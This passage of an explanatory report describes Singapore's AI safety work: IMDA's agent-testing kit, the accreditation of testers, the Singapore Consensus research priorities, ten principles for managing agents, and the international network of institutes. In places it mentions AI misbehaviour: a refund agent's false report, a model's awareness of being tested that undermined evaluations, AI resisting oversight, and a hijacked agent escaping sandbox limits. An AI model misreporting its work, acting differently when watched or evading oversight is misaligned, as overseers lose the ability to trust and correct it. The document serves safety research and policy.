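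### Guidance for companies

IMDA turned some of these lessons into advice on 14 October 2026, when it launched a starter kit for testing agents. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the kit has four steps, in which a company identifies the risks, designs tests, analyses the results and activity logs, and then keeps monitoring and retesting. IMDA tells companies to examine everything an agent does during a task as well as its final output. Seah and colleagues had recommended the same thing, and the refund agent's false report illustrates why.

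The kit is IMDA's but draws on the institute's work. IMDA also consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that use or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, as Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. The new kit extends IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, released in January for chatbots and other language-model applications. The starter kit covers five risks and includes advice on how much testing is enough and what score is good enough to go live.

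Companies that lack the skills to run such tests can hire outside testers, but may struggle to tell good ones from bad. Participants in a 2025 trial of application testing asked for an accreditation scheme, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). Josephine Teo announced one in May 2026, as EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports. In October the foundation accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

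The foundation assesses each firm's technical competence, track record and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing, so a firm qualified to test chatbots may not be qualified to test agents. Accrediting a firm does not certify that any AI system is safe.

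## What part does it play in the Singapore Consensus and the international network?

IMDA staff helped write and organise the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities published in 2025 and revised in 2026. The Digital Trust Centre had only a small visible part in it. In the international network of AI safety institutes, Singapore has led joint tests and worked on languages other than English.

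### The 2025 edition

A committee of eight academics wrote the first draft of the Consensus. They included Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. It also used research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, the British institute and others.

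More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss the draft, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The institute posted the revised version on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. The discussion probably refined the draft more than it changed its direction.

Song and colleagues divide the research into three areas. One is risk assessment, which means working out how likely and how severe a harm would be. An open problem is how to let outside auditors test a model thoroughly without giving them a chance to steal it. A solution might make companies more willing to let a body like the Singapore AI Safety Institute examine their models.

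Development means building a system that behaves as it should. Researchers need ways to verify that a system meets its specification and to validate that the specification is right. For example, a bank's chatbot might always follow a rule against revealing account numbers and still be unsafe because the rule doesn't cover passwords.

Control means watching a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give the example of keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it.

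### What rivals might share

Song and colleagues argue that competing companies and countries could share this work in some areas without losing much. They call these "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. Their first example is risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer has to act. A company that works out how much help with a cyberattack is too much would lose little by telling the others.

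However, a shared threshold could hurt the company whose model crosses it first. Some safety information is also dangerous to share. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could help an attacker. Canada's institute recommends that testers explain their methods openly but withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Bengio and colleagues also make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

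### The 2026 edition

The second meeting took place in May 2026 at a hotel on Sentosa, a resort island in Singapore. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) gives the dates as 17 to 19 May, while Bengio and colleagues count only the last two days. The new edition followed in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The updated Singapore Consensus has a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers preparing society for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. In 2025 this was a subsection of control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. The work includes patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that an attacker who gets help from a model still can't buy the materials.

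Bengio and colleagues also count misuse among the problems they now consider critical, especially cyberattacks and nonconsensual sexual images. New models have increased the number of vulnerabilities researchers find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Another critical problem is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, including by removing their safeguards. By common benchmarks, these models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

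The remaining critical problem is AI that resists or undermines human oversight. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often mentioned that it might be in a test, and concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's real alignment. The Singapore institute had seen some signs of the same behaviour in its own agent tests. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes it harder for people to check the supervision.

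### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report to the 2026 edition sets out ten principles for managing AI agents.

| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give the agent only the access its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted, and on whose authority |
| Auditability | Keep records from which others can reconstruct its actions |
| Validated deployment | Test the agent to a standard that matches its autonomy and the risks |
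| Adversarial resilience | Make it able to withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| Multi-agent stability | Stop errors from spreading between agents |
| Runtime assurance | Keep checking that it still behaves as it did when approved |
| Interruptibility | Let people pause, redirect, stop and reverse it |
| Legibility | Make its reasoning understandable to people |
| Human oversight | Have people decide at the points where it matters most |

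Under least privilege, an agent that schedules meetings would get access to the calendar but not the payroll, and would lose its calendar access when the task changed. Developers can also confine an agent to an isolated environment. Anthropic's engineers argue that isolation must cover both files and network connections, because a hijacked agent could use whichever was left unrestricted to escape the limits on the other.

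Interruptibility requires a stop mechanism outside the agent's control. Some developers propose that the operator first slow the agent down, then cut off its access to sensitive resources, and shut it down only if necessary. Others want "undo" functions that reverse a group of actions at once. These would help with a wrongly deleted calendar entry but not with a leaked password, and leaks were the main danger in the institute's tests with Korea.

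Human oversight weakens when people who have to approve every step get used to the prompts and start clicking "yes" without reading them. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend asking for approval mainly when an action is risky or irreversible, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. But the institute's tests showed that an agent that handles one task well may be unreliable on another, so a good record should justify relaxing the requirement only for similar tasks.

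When several companies or regulators have independently adopted a principle, the companion report treats that as a sign of convergence. This shows that the principles are popular, but not that they work. The frameworks it cites for several principles include IMDA's own, which is not entirely independent support because IMDA staff helped write the volume. Bengio and colleagues call the findings exploratory and say the principles cover agents that malfunction or are attacked or misused, but not an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and pursues the wrong goal.

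### Whose work was it?

Two of the five writing coordinators in 2025, Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred, came from IMDA. Lam Kwok Yan, the only person listed under the Singapore AISI, was an individual contributor. He was not a committee member or a coordinator.

By 2026 IMDA had a larger role. Lee sat on the 14-member steering committee, and Wilfred and a colleague were among the seven writing coordinators. IMDA also provided four of the seven secretariat members. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety.

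Neither Lam nor the Digital Trust Centre appears in the 2026 list of contributors. The list includes people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, but nobody is listed under Singapore's institute. A member of the centre's staff could still have attended without contributing to the text.

Luke Ong, who served on both committees, works at NTU but is not listed as part of the Digital Trust Centre. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, which had several contributors in 2026, is a separate organisation from the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

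Singapore AISI describes its role as "contributions in events" such as these meetings. The Consensus is best described as a project of IMDA and outside scientists, and is the institute's work only in the sense that IMDA has overall responsibility for the institute.

### How much did they agree on?

The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything. Song and colleagues describe rounds of comments but no vote, and say the text reflects "points of broad consensus".

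The Consensus was also fairly easy to agree on, because both editions set priorities for technical research and leave out research on AI policy. Bengio and colleagues say theirs is "not a policy document". The 2025 contributors included employees of OpenAI and Meta, which are developing the most powerful AI, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt that development. They could all support better tests without agreeing on what should happen when a model fails one.

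The list's breadth makes it less useful to a funder. The 2026 edition groups its priorities into seven policy areas, from child safety to biological weapons, and nearly all safety researchers would find their subject included. The critical problems narrow the choice somewhat, but Bengio and colleagues do not rank them.

Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the first edition a "living document" and invites researchers to comment. Published criticism and replies to it are hard to find. No funder or laboratory appears to have said publicly that it changed its plans because of the Consensus. The 2026 edition's summary says the second meeting was meant to drive investment in safety research, but mentions no grant or programme that resulted from the first. According to Bengio and colleagues, investment in AI's capabilities still outpaces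 work on safety.

Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have avoided many of the recent incidents with existing methods, so a better research agenda might not have prevented them. They add that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt good practice. Incentives and accountability are policy questions, which the Consensus leaves to others.

### The Network

On 21 May 2024, one day before it had an institute, Singapore joined nine other countries and the European Union in declaring a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government.

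Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the American government announced in September that Kenya would be the last member. The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

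Governments and foundations committed more than US$11 million at the network's launch for research on the risks of AI-generated content. Singapore is not among the donors listed in the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, but it helped lead the first joint test.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex noted the loss of the word "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their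 names, which probably made it easier for the Network to do the same. The membership was unchanged in July 2026.

Singapore's largest contribution has been to the third joint exercise, where it led the work on fraud and data leaks. Seah and colleagues write that France and Kenya contributed new tasks and tools, while Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English results. Every member except the United States took part.

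In smaller projects, the institute worked with Japan on translating local safety benchmarks and with Canada on whether judge models grade consistently across languages. Multilingual evaluation is a sensible speciality for an institute without guaranteed early access to frontier models, because it can do useful work on public models.

The institute also wrote a paper for the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul on how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. It covers choosing the relevant risks, building a realistic test environment, and measuring how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. Testing the whole system matters because a model's performance can depend on its set-up. In the institute's tests with Korea, the same models performed differently in the two countries' set-ups. At the same meeting, the Network presented its first guide to good practice,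 meant for independent testers.

### South-East Asia

Singapore is the Network's only member from South-East Asia. The institute runs workshops and red teaming challenges to help its neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) learn to test AI. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, says a regional challenge brought in experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, as well as from China, India, Japan and South Korea. It also describes how ASEAN's working group on AI governance uses regional guides to adapt international principles to South-East Asia.

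Attendance at these events is well documented, but there is little evidence on whether the attendees' countries can now run such tests themselves. The nine languages in the Network's third exercise included Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, but none of the region's languages, such as Indonesian, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese.

### Between China and the West

The Consensus is good evidence that Singapore can bring Chinese and Western researchers together. Two of the eight committee members in 2025 came from Chinese institutions, as did four of the 14 in 2026, or five counting the head of Concordia AI. The 2025 contributors included Chinese academics and researchers from state-backed laboratories. The 2026 list added employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, alongside people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No one from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers,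 is on either list.

The evidence on governments is much weaker. Two contributors in 2026 came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry, but neither edition lists anyone from an American federal agency. China has never belonged to the Network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) called China's absence notable because it had attended the first AI safety summit in Britain in 2023. Singapore's membership in both the Consensus and the Network does not give Chinese researchers a part in the Network's tests.

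Singapore's ministers want governments to go further. At a forum on ties with China in September 2026, Tan Kiat How called for common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting, even where countries regulate AI differently (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). That month Singapore also joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models.

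Two days after Tan's speech, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the United Nations that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan said it was too late to halt development, partly because of superpower rivalry. He also suggested an international body to set common technical standards for AI, and wanted every country to have a say in the rules. The Network already develops common testing methods, but it has only ten members, not including China, so it is far from the body he described.
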